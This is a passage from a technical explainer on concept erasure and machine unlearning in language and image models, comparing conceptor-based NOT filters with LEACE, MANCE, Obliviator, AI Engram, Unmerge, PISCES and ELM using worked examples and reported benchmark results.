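LEACE and mean projection hide a concept from linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model are nonlinear and can combine whatever a filter leaves in ways that no linear classifier can. Jaeger's reservoirs are also nonlinear, but there the filter has much more control over the network's later states.

### Filtering a loop and filtering a stack

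A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of blocks. A block normalises the activation x, computes something from it and adds the result back:

x → x + block(norm(x))

The "x +" is the skip connection. It carries a running total, called the residual stream, from the first block to the last. Attention blocks also take input from the residual streams of earlier tokens.

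| | Reservoir | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| When the filter acts | At every update | Usually at one layer |
| What one fits it to | States driven by a known signal | Activations from example texts |
| Routes around the filter | None | Unfiltered tokens, and the skip connection if the filter acts only on a block's output |
| Scale afterwards | tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1 | Normalisation rescales the activation before each block |
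| If the network rebuilds the pattern | The same filter damps it again | The pattern stays, unless later layers have filters too |

When a filter acts on the residual stream itself at every token, all information from earlier layers passes through it. Later layers can still rebuild a concept, because the filter removes only some directions and the rest of the stream encodes which words the text contains. For example, if NOT removes a politeness direction at layer 10, the stream may still encode the presence of "please", and layer 12 can compute politeness from that.

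Normalisation can also amplify a feature that NOT has shrunk. In the earlier example, NOT at α = 1 changed a polite text's length and tone features from (3, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.4), reducing tone by a fifth. If the next block rescales every activation to norm √2, the tone it receives is 0.23 without the filter and 1.13 with it, almost five times larger. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), rescaling alone offset about 30 percent of a removed attention head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and measured on the tokens where the head mattered most.

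### When two features agree

Suppose a layer has two features. The first is 1 if the question is in French and −1 if it is in English, and the second encodes the language of the answer in the same way. All four combinations are equally common. The concept "the answer is in the language of the question" is present when the two features are equal.

The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, so the concept is already linearly erased and LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two features is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent, so a nonlinear classifier can detect the concept perfectly.

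The present cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have variance 2 along the sum direction (1, 1)/√2 and none along the difference direction (1, −1)/√2. If we fit a conceptor to them, its hard NOT therefore deletes the sum direction. Every present case becomes 0, while the absent cases keep the value √2 or −√2 on the difference direction. The length of the filtered activation now separates present from absent cases perfectly. Before the filter, all four activations had the same length, so NOT has made the concept easier to read.

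A soft NOT at α = 1 shrinks the present cases to a third of their length and leaves the absent cases unchanged. If the next block rescales every activation to length √2, it undoes the filter by returning the present cases to exactly where they were.

Normalisation can also make things worse. Add a third feature that is always 1, and centre the conceptor so that the hard NOT leaves this constant alone. The next block rescales every activation to length √3:

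| Concept | Original activation | After hard NOT | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1.73) |
| Absent | (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, 1) | unchanged | unchanged |

After the filter, the third feature is 1.73 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent, so even a linear classifier can now detect the concept, which none could before.

A projection that deletes the answer's language erases the concept, because it leaves only the question's language, which is French half the time whether or not the answer matches. A conceptor computed from the cases where the concept is present doesn't identify this projection, because it describes only how those cases vary. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) searches for such projections directly, by learning an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank that makes the distribution of activations as similar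 as possible across the concept's values. The learned projection has the same form as a hard NOT, but labels determine which directions it deletes.

### How language models encode concepts

The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often linear filters miss real concepts. Some real concepts do need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic such as adding days to a weekday.

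A circle lies in a plane, so a linear filter can remove it by deleting that plane. Deleting only one direction in the plane would not be enough, because it would project the circle onto a line where some or all of the days remain distinct. Projecting seven equally spaced days onto the line through Monday and the centre keeps Monday separate and merges the other six into three pairs. On most other lines, all seven stay distinct. A conceptor fitted to all the days would have two large eigenvalues and could cover the whole plane, which is an advantage over a single steering vector.

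The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's layer-2 activations around it in equal steps. The model's later activations and output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Activations for different times of day did not fill the gaps between weekdays. Over 22 clock hours, 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane, so deleting that plane should hardly affect how the model encodes the time of day. Uncertainty about the day mostly moved activations towards or away from the centre of the circle. A soft NOT that shrinks both directions equally also moves them towards the centre, so it might lower the model's confidence about the day without erasing which day it is.

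Many-valued concepts such as animals or countries have no natural circular order. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) models them as affine subspaces, which are subspaces shifted away from the origin. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for locating six such concepts in four language models. They sampled points from each recovered shape, mixed them into the model's activations, and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for relevance, variety, fluency and following instructions. On Gemma-3-1B, five methods that use affine subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59, while two that use one direction scored 1.04 and 0.68.

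Much of that gap comes from the shift, which the single-direction methods lacked. Random points scattered around the concept's average activation scored 1.39 without using any particular directions, but did much worse on the other three models. This fits the suspicion that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' November filters worked partly by pulling activations towards an average. It also matters for removal, because a centred NOT preserves the average and so leaves the shift in place.

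There is good evidence that many concepts are close to linear. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) changed the gender in embeddings of 628 short biographies, then decoded the embeddings back into text. With a nonlinear method, 85 percent of the gendered words in the new text matched the intended gender. Linear maps fitted to imitate that method, one for each gender, reached 92 percent. Adding the difference between the average male and female embeddings reached 46 percent, so the change is nearly linear but more than a shift.

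However, changing a concept is easier than hiding it. Avitan and colleagues used small neural networks as fresh probes on 13 language models. After LEACE and a second closed-form step, the probes averaged 56.3 percent accuracy on sycophancy, compared with 56.0 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The probes still beat this baseline by 14.8 percentage points for gender and 11.5 for the safety of a response.

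### Later layers that restore a concept

Several studies removed information at one point in a network and tested whether it was present in later layers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to remove a word's part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained new classifiers on every later layer. When the word was unmasked, removal from any one of the first seven layers left the classifiers' accuracy only 5.7 to 12.7 points below normal. When the word was masked, removal from the second layer left their accuracy between 32.7 and 42.1 percent. This suggests that BERT mostly rebuilt the part of speech from the word itself.

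*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes an even quicker recovery. LEACE removed the linearly readable spatial extent of objects from the stream after the first block. One attention step later, a linear probe could explain 90.9 percent of the variance in spatial extent, compared with 91.2 percent without the edit. This does not settle whether the model recomputed the old feature or formed a different one. The edit also damaged the encoding of redshift, a different property, which recovered only in part. At the end of the encoder, a linear probe still explained 5.4 percentage points less of the variance in redshift than it did without the edit, compared with a drop of 1.1 points after a control edit.

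Behaviour can also survive because one layer compensates for the loss of another, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found when researchers disabled an attention layer of a language model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace such compensation to parts of the network that already counteracted the removed signal. In each of the four models they studied, which judge statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer.

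They varied these neurons' true-or-false signal with a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later direction r to the answer followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ_r is the strength of the dependence. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably. In 52 of these, γ_r was negative, so they opposed the signal, and weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. The other 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the whole network.

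A soft NOT filter that shrinks the signal to a fifth of its size, keeping the midpoint fixed, sets λ to 0.2. If the linear law holds for this edit, it triggers four fifths of the compensation that complete removal would, and even a much weaker filter would trigger some.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with the 30 percent in the earlier study, though the two studies measured different things. Compensation also occurs without damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token during ordinary processing.

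Backup components are also hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The method therefore removes the main components first and looks for others that become more important. Conceptors fitted to an intact model have the same limitation, since the activations they summarise may not show what a backup would do after the main components are removed.

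### Erasing a concept nonlinearly

Nonlinear erasure has a stricter goal than LEACE. No classifier of any kind should be able to predict the concept from the activations, so the activations and the concept must be statistically independent.

Adding nonlinear features and then erasing linearly can fail to reach this goal. In the language example, if the added feature were the product of the two original ones, LEACE would delete it, but anyone could recover it by multiplying the two remaining features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make this objection to earlier methods that erase linearly in an enlarged feature space. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to minimise a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent.

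Avitan and colleagues' MANCE starts from the idea that natural activations fill only a thin, possibly curved region of the space, called a manifold. Leaving this region may damage other information, so MANCE keeps its edits close to it:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept. For each activation, find the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the prediction's direction that lies along these, and give more weight to directions with more variation.
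3. Scale the result to a vector u of length 1 and replace x with x − s(u'x)u. The step size s keeps the move within a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.
4. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight.

With s = 1, the third step is a hard NOT of a single line. Each activation gets its own line, so the whole edit is nonlinear. The weighting in the second step is much like that of a conceptor of the neighbouring activations.

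A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions in which the concept's presence changes the variance most. In the language example, these are the sum and difference of the two features, so deleting them erases both features along with the concept. Two directions are a small part of a layer with thousands of numbers.

The evaluation covered 119 settings, of which 39 paired each of the 13 language models with sycophancy, gender and safety, and 80 covered face attributes in an image model. Leakage is how much more accurate a newly trained nonlinear probe is than always guessing the more common answer. Damage is the loss of accuracy on something the edit should preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows each method's average leakage on the language models, in percentage points, over the settings where it stayed within the allowed damage. The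 brackets give the number of those settings where leakage was at most half a point.

| Method | Damage of at most 1 point | Damage of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.7 (8 of 39) |
| LEACE and variance step | 9.6 (12 of 30) | 8.9 (16 of 38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 1.8 (24 of 39) |
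| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (34 of 38) |

LEACE does little damage, but a nonlinear probe can still recover much of what it was meant to remove. MANCE++ brings the probe close to chance, also with little damage. Some of its advantage comes from the scoring, because Avitan and colleagues picked each method's best round using the same data on which they report results. This favours a method with 60 rounds over LEACE, which has a single result, but it can't explain a gap of 17 points. The comparison with Obliviator is less certain, since another table in the paper shows Obliviator within the limits in only 13 of the 39 settings.

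The probes that measured leakage had 128 hidden units, while the network that guided the edits had 512. A stronger probe might find more.

Avitan and colleagues tested a version without the manifold, which left 6 to 10 points of leakage. That version also dropped the limit on each activation's step, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of staying on the manifold. MANCE took about eight minutes on one model, compared with under four seconds for LEACE.

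Other recent methods erase a concept by moving activations into a new representation. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder whose output should be independent of the concept. A decoder has to reconstruct the original activation from that output and the concept's label, so the encoder must preserve everything except the concept. They prove that perfect independence and perfect reconstruction together guarantee ideal nonlinear erasure if the concept is independent of everything else in the activation.

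This condition does not hold in the main test, which uses biographies in which gender and profession are related, but the method still worked well. With BERT activations, probes identified gender about 56 percent of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74 percent of the time. When probes could identify gender equally well after Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 56 percent without profession labels and 61 percent with them.

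MUtE transforms the activations of each class separately until they all follow the same bell-shaped distribution. To choose the transformation for a new activation, MUtE must first predict the concept it is erasing, and a wrong prediction leaves some information about that concept in the activation. On the same collection of biographies, MUtE reduced the accuracy of gender probes to chance and lowered profession accuracy from 80.0 to 70.2 percent.

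The encoder's output and Obliviator's are not ordinary activations, so a language model can't simply continue from them. A negated conceptor is much weaker at erasing, but its output can be fed straight back into the model.

### What perfect erasure must cost

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a bound on what can survive. Let X be the activation, A the concept and Z the erased activation. The information I(Z;X) that Z carries about X splits into I(Z;A), which concerns the concept, and I(Z;X|A), which concerns everything else. Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, so

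I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. In the language example, the activation holds two bits and the concept is worth one, so at most one bit can survive. Keeping only the question's language reaches this limit. In general, the paper shows how to reach it when the classes have the same distribution apart from a relabelling of the points.

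The bound concerns only the number of bits, not their usefulness. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, all nurses or engineers, and that 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men are nurses. After perfect erasure of gender, any classifier must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. Its error rate is at least |0.9 − q| for women and |q − 0.1| for men. The average of the two is at least 0.4 for any q, so no classifier can predict profession with more than 60 percent accuracy, even if the original activations revealed it perfectly.

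The face experiments with MANCE++ show the same conflict. When the attributes to be preserved were those least correlated with the target, MANCE++ kept the damage within 1 point for 39 of 40 attributes. When they were the most correlated, as lipstick is with gender, it did so for only 19.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a related limit on removing concepts from image generators. The limit is γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L, where γ is the harm to neighbouring concepts, κ is the entanglement of the concepts, ε is how incomplete the erasure is, and L is a positive constant. For entangled concepts, perfect erasure (ε = 0) therefore does some harm. The results of thirteen removal methods were consistent with this limit.

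### A conceptor at every layer

Putting a negated conceptor after every layer would make a transformer more like a reservoir, because a filter would act on whatever the layers rebuild of the pattern. As with LEACE, one would have to fit the filters one layer at a time, starting from the first.

Even mild filters would compound across layers. Suppose that the filter at each of 30 layers keeps 83 percent of the signal along the same direction. Only 0.4 percent of what the first layer wrote in that direction would then reach the end of the skip connection, compared with 83 percent of what the last layer wrote. Normalisation would offset some of this loss. The filters would also weaken every other concept that uses the direction.

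Yifei and colleagues came closest to testing the idea when they applied filters after every layer of BERT, but they trained no probes to see whether gender was still readable or where it returned. None of the conceptor studies described here tested filtered activations with a nonlinear probe or measured how later layers of a large language model respond to NOT. Avitan and colleagues didn't measure how later layers respond to MANCE either, since they edited stored activations from one layer and did not feed them back into the model.

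Even if a concept is erased perfectly from each activation, a later layer may still recompute it. Suppose the concept is whether a question and its answer are in the same language, and one token's activation encodes only the question's language while a later token's encodes only the answer's. Neither activation alone contains the concept, so an eraser that works on one activation at a time has nothing to remove. An attention block at the next layer can then combine the two and compute whether the languages match. To prevent this, an eraser would have to make the activations of all the tokens jointly independent of the concept, but conceptors, LEACE and MANCE all edit one activation at a time.

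## How does NOT compare with unlearning in the weights?

Whoever runs a network with a NOT filter can switch the filter off. Unlearning changes the weights, and researchers judge it by comparing the edited network with one that was never trained on the removed material.

### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

Suppose a company has trained a model on a dataset and must now remove part of the data, the forget set. By the strictest standard, the edited model must be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the rest, the retain set. Training is partly random, so the editing procedure must produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Retraining meets this standard by definition. Another exact method splits the data among several models in advance, so that deleting an item requires retraining only the model trained on it.

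All other methods are approximate, and comparing weights is a poor way to judge them. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, found that the weights of two independently retrained image classifiers differed by a relative error of 0.72 to 0.73. A classifier that had seen the forget set and had not been edited was 0.75 away from a retrained one, hardly further. Researchers therefore compare behaviour, often with the tug-of-war score:

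(1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set)

Each gap is the absolute difference in accuracy between the edited model and the retrained model. Gaps of 2, 3 and 2 percentage points give a score of 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.93. The score falls if the edited model forgets either less or more than the retrained one.

Forgetting too much is a risk, because removing examples is different from removing what they show. Tang and colleagues tried to remove half the training images of five kinds of tree. A model retrained without those images would still recognise the trees from the other half. Their method lowered accuracy on both halves alike, because it removes what the images have in common. It had almost no effect on randomly chosen images, which share no concept, and no other method they tried matched retraining either.

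Retraining a language model without the data to be forgotten usually takes too much compute, even if the retrained model is only used for comparison. TOFU, a common benchmark, avoids this problem by fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about invented authors, so that training a comparison model without some of those authors takes little compute. Its "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the answer probabilities of the unlearned model and the comparison model, so a high value means only that the test found no difference.

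For knowledge from the original training, such as the plot of Harry Potter, researchers have no retrained model to compare against. They therefore test only whether the model answers questions on the topic badly, keeps its other abilities, writes fluently and resists attempts to recover the knowledge. A model can pass all these tests without resembling a retrained one.

### Folding NOT into a matrix

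A negated conceptor can also become part of the weights. If a matrix W receives the filtered activation (I − C)x, its output is W(I − C)x, so one can discard the filter and use

W' = W(I − C)

For the centred filter with a gain, x → m + β(I − C)(x − m), the layer's weight matrix W becomes βW(I − C), and its bias gains the term W(m − β(I − C)m).

In a reservoir, multiplying the factor I − C into both the recurrent weights and the readout reproduces the filter exactly, because these are the two matrices applied to the activation. If the owner edits only the recurrent weights, the readout still receives the unfiltered activation.

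A transformer is harder to edit because its skip connection has no weights to multiply by I − C. Editing one matrix changes only what that matrix receives, so every other matrix that reads the residual stream still receives the full pattern.

The owner therefore has to edit either all the matrices that read from the stream or all those that write to it. In the language model Llama-3.2-1B, five matrices in each of the 16 blocks read from the stream: the query, key and value matrices of attention, and the "gate" and "up" matrices of the MLP (the part of a block that processes each token separately). With the output matrix, that makes 81. Two matrices in each block write to the stream, which with the embedding matrix makes 33. For the matrices that write, the factor goes on the left, as (I − C)W, because the filter acts on their output.

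Editing both kinds applies the filter twice, so a factor of 0.2 becomes 0.04. With a hard NOT, editing one kind is enough. If no matrix can write in the deleted directions, the stream never contains anything there. Editing only the embedding matrix would not be enough, because any later block could write the pattern again.

Folding the filter into the weights also changes its effect. Later layers can restore the directions that a filter at layer 10 deletes, but edited readers don't respond to those directions even if they are restored. If one fits C to the normalised activations that a reader receives, the filter acts after normalisation, which then cannot amplify what NOT has shrunk. The model can still compute the concept from other directions.

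A soft NOT folded into the weights can still be inverted. Anyone who knows C can recover the original weights W from the edited weights W' as W'(I − C)⁻¹. Someone with the right aperture and texts similar to those used to compute C could estimate it, starting with the first edited block, because the edit doesn't change that block's inputs.

### Using the retain set

W(I − C) also weakens directions that other patterns use. Jaeger's A ∧ ¬C estimates those patterns' directions from the total used space, but someone with a retain set can compute its conceptor B directly. C ∧ ¬B then represents the directions that are in C but not in B, and removing them gives the edited matrix W¬(C ∧ ¬B).

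Kodge, Saha and Roy used a hard version of this idea in *Deep Unlearning* (2024). As Tang and colleagues describe it, the method runs a few samples through the network and finds the main directions of each layer's input for the forget set and for the retain set. It removes the shared part from the forget directions and suppresses what is left in the weights. With P_F and P_R as the hard projections onto the two sets of directions, the basic edit is

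W' = W(I − P_F(I − P_R))

An input from the retain set lies in the range of P_R, so I − P_R maps it to zero and the layer responds as before. The layer gives no response to an input that lies only in the forget directions.

The table shows, for several edits, the share of each direction that the edited matrix still receives. The edits are applied to the three-direction example from the discussion of Jaeger's AND-NOT, in which each pattern has variance 4 wherever it is active. The ideal shares are 1, 1 and 0.

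| Edit | Only the retained pattern uses it | Both use it | Only the unwanted pattern uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT, I − C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AND-NOT with the retain set, ¬(C ∧ ¬B) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| Hard projections (Kodge and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Engram, full strength | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unmerge, with λ = 1 and γ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

AND-NOT works much better here than it did for Jaeger, because the retained pattern is known. The hard projections are ideal only because the example is so simple. In a real layer, the retain set may use every direction to some degree. P_R is then the identity and the edit removes nothing, unless we choose which weakly used directions to ignore. Kodge and colleagues handle this with two scaling factors.

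### AI Engram

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, avoid the cut-off by weighing the two uses of each direction against each other. An engram is the neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory. Kwon and colleagues look for the part W_F of a weight matrix that accounts for the layer's response to the forget set and responds as little as possible to the retain set. Let X_F and X_R hold the layer's inputs for the two sets. The cost to minimise is

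‖(W − W_F)X_F‖² + ‖W_F X_R‖²

Let S_F and S_R be the sums of xx' over the two sets. Setting the derivative to zero gives (W_F − W)S_F + W_F S_R = 0, and hence

W_F = W S_F (S_F + S_R)†

With several concepts, the part of W that belongs to concept i is W S_i (S_1 + … + S_n)†. Unlearning the concept means multiplying this part by an edit strength a and subtracting the result from W.

This is the conceptor formula R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹ with the covariance of the other concepts in place of α⁻²I. The penalties correspond in the same way. The conceptor objective penalizes large entries through α⁻²‖C‖², and the engram objective penalizes the engram's response to the other concepts. In Jaeger's interpretation, α⁻² is the variance of noise that is equally strong in all directions. In an engram, the other concepts take the place of this noise, so the engram has little effect on directions they use heavily.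 Removing one class takes away 10 percent of a direction that ten classes use equally and all of a direction that only this class uses.

If the retained data cover the whole space, the parts of all the concepts sum to W, so one can compute them once and then subtract any combination in any order. Jaeger's remark that selective unlearning is impossible was about someone who has only the combined record, so it does not apply to this method, which keeps the statistics of each concept.

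Weighing is still a compromise, because in the earlier example of a pattern stored twice, deleting one copy halves the response to both. A retrained network would keep the other copy whole. Kwon and colleagues also present the formula as the solution under the rule that W_F must not respond to the retain set at all. If the retain set spans the layer's input space, that rule would force W_F to be zero. The formula instead minimises the softer cost function above, and they acknowledge that it acts as a soft filter.

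In the main image tests, AI Engram removed one class from a trained classifier. Its tug-of-war score was 0.984 on CIFAR-10, where the best of six other methods scored 0.956, and 0.983 on CIFAR-100, where the best competitor scored 0.980. Each method's settings were chosen by this score, which requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. With a fixed strength of 1, AI Engram scored 0.930 on CIFAR-10 and 0.988 on CIFAR-100. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, removing a class lowered accuracy on related classes, such as other trees, by 0.8 points on average and hardly affected the rest.

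The TOFU experiment removed a tenth of the data, called the forget set, from Llama-3.2-1B. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell from the model's outputs that it was trained on the forget set.

| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO (gradient training) | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 |
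| RMU (gradient training) | 0.757 | 0.866 | 0.747 | 0.680 |
| AI Engram, strength set for each matrix | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 |
| AI Engram, one strength throughout | 0.698 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.483 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 |

AI Engram forgot more than the two trained methods but did poorly on privacy, the measure closest to the strict standard. One reason may be that Kwon and colleagues treat the untrained network as all zeros. A full-strength edit therefore removes the network's response to the forget set, whereas a retrained network still responds to questions about authors it has never seen.

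Unified Concept Editing, which other researchers developed for image generators, uses S_F(S_F + S_R + λI)⁻¹, which would be an ordinary conceptor without S_R. Kwon and colleagues suspect that it scores lower than AI Engram because the λI term disturbs every direction. But their search also covered λ = 0, and AI Engram scored only 0.04 higher when it used the same strength for every matrix. Most of the gap appears to come from AI Engram setting the strength for each matrix separately.

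They also found that editing only the query, key and gate matrices gave the same overall score as editing all the matrices, 0.819, while editing all except these three kinds gave 0.238. So one can suppress an answer without editing every matrix that reads the stream. This is weaker than removing the information, because the value, "up" and output matrices can still read it.

### Unmerge

Tang and colleagues' method, Unmerge, describes the forget and retain sets by their directions alone. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular directions for the forget set and those of V the k main directions for the retain set. For a network trained from scratch, the exact solution of their cost function is

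W' = W(I − a U M U'), with M = ((1 + γ)I + λ U'VV'U)⁻¹

Here a is the edit strength, λ is the penalty for disturbing retained directions, and γ is a general penalty on large edits. If the angle between a forget direction and the retain directions has cosine σ, the edit removes a fraction a/(1 + γ + λσ²) of that forget direction. This fraction is largest for directions that only the forget set uses. Unlike AI Engram, Unmerge does not account for how strongly each set uses a shared direction.

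If the model started from a public checkpoint, Unmerge edits only the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. This comes closer to the strict standard, since retraining would start from the same checkpoint.

The table gives results for networks that started from pretrained weights. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups of five classes, and the Tiny ImageNet figures are for ten classes of dogs and cats. NegGrad+ trains the network to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. SalUn gives the images in the forget set random labels and retrains the weights that matter most for those images.

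| Method | CIFAR-100: score | CIFAR-100: seconds | Tiny ImageNet: score | Tiny ImageNet: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.899 | 23 | 0.888 | 93 |
| SalUn | 0.937 | 112 | 0.844 | 671 |
| Kodge and colleagues | 0.962 | 8 | 0.819 | 22 |
| Unmerge, directions by variance | 0.985 | 8 | 0.964 | 71 |
| Unmerge, directions by class label | 0.950 | 22 | 0.990 | 99 |

The last two rows differ in how they choose U. One takes the directions in which the forget set varies most, as a conceptor would. The other trains a linear classifier to tell each forget class from the retained data and uses the classifiers' directions. For networks trained from scratch, the classifier directions did best on both datasets. They also overlapped less with the retained directions. In the final layer, their average overlap was between 0.08 and 0.20, compared with about 0.5 for the directions chosen by variance.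 Choosing directions by variance has this same weakness in NOT.

Tang and colleagues dropped terms from the cost function and found that, in these networks, nearly all of Unmerge's advantage over plain projection came from the penalty for disturbing retained directions. Plain projection amounts to a hard NOT of the forget directions.

The formula idealises the method. In practice, Tang and colleagues stop the optimisation after 100 steps because the exact solution removes too little when the overlap is high. They also use strengths that reverse the contribution of some directions, in one case to about −0.7 of the original. They suspect that this makes up for traces of the forget set outside the k directions. NOT can shrink a direction but cannot reverse it.

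Accuracy also depends on which layers are edited. Leaving the first 35 or 40 convolutional layers unedited raised accuracy on retained and test images by 2 to 5 points. Early layers detect edges and textures that all classes share, and the overlap in those layers was between 0.8 and 1.

Evidence from language models is preliminary. On TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13 and a utility of 0.630. RMU, the strongest alternative tested at default settings, reached a forget quality of 0.09 and a utility of 0.633.

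### Methods that do not start from covariance

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, look for the concept inside the weights. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the rows of its output matrix. Their method, PISCES, edits these vectors in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, supplies a list of candidate features. PISCES keeps those that promote or suppress words typical of the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection.
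2. The autoencoder breaks each MLP vector into features. PISCES selects the vectors that contain a chosen feature strongly.
3. In those vectors it sets the feature to a negative value, rebuilds the vector and puts it back into the model.

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), uses the model's own judgement of what counts as knowledge of a topic. Their method, ELM, compares how likely the next token is after a prefix such as "written by an expert" and after one such as "written by a novice". The target distribution is

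P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × (P(token | novice) / P(token | expert))^η

If a token has probability 0.3 normally, 0.4 for the expert and 0.1 for the novice, then at η = 1 its target probability is 0.075 before rescaling. ELM trains small additions to the weights of early layers to match this target on the forget set, while keeping the original probabilities on a retain set. The trained model imitates a novice, so it may not resemble a model that never saw the material.

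Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy fell from 64.4 to 29.7 percent on biology and from 44.3 to 27.2 percent on cybersecurity, where random guessing would score 25 percent on either. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 58.5 to 56.6 percent. Linear probes found little trace of the knowledge in any layer, and an automated search for adversarial prompts failed after 5,000 steps.

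Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with four methods on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium. They asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept and had another language model mark the answers. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. "Related" questions cover similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The last column gives accuracy on the concept after further training.

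| Model and method | Concept | Related | MMLU | Concept, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
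| Llama 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

MEMIT edits individual facts, and RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations on the forget set. Before further training, PISCES removed about as much as the best alternative on each model. It damaged related knowledge less on Gemma, but on Llama its lead over RMU was within the margin of error.

PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a clear feature for the concept. It worked well for baseball and golf but less well for uranium, for which it found no precise feature. It also leaves the attention layers unchanged, although they may store some of the knowledge.

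Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, combine sparse autoencoder features with gradient training. They collect the features most active on the forget set, find the subspace these features span, and penalise any weight change outside it. On cybersecurity questions, their method reduced accuracy 3.2 percent further than RMU did. Conceptor-aided backpropagation, by contrast, keeps weight changes out of the space that old tasks use.

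The literature does not consistently distinguish erasure from unlearning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses PISCES under concept erasure, although PISCES edits weights to remove knowledge from the model.

### Knowledge that returns

The last column of the table comes from a test that Deeb and Roger devised. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained each edited model further on text about the concept, after removing every passage that contained an answer to a test question. A model that had lost the answers could not have relearned them from this text.

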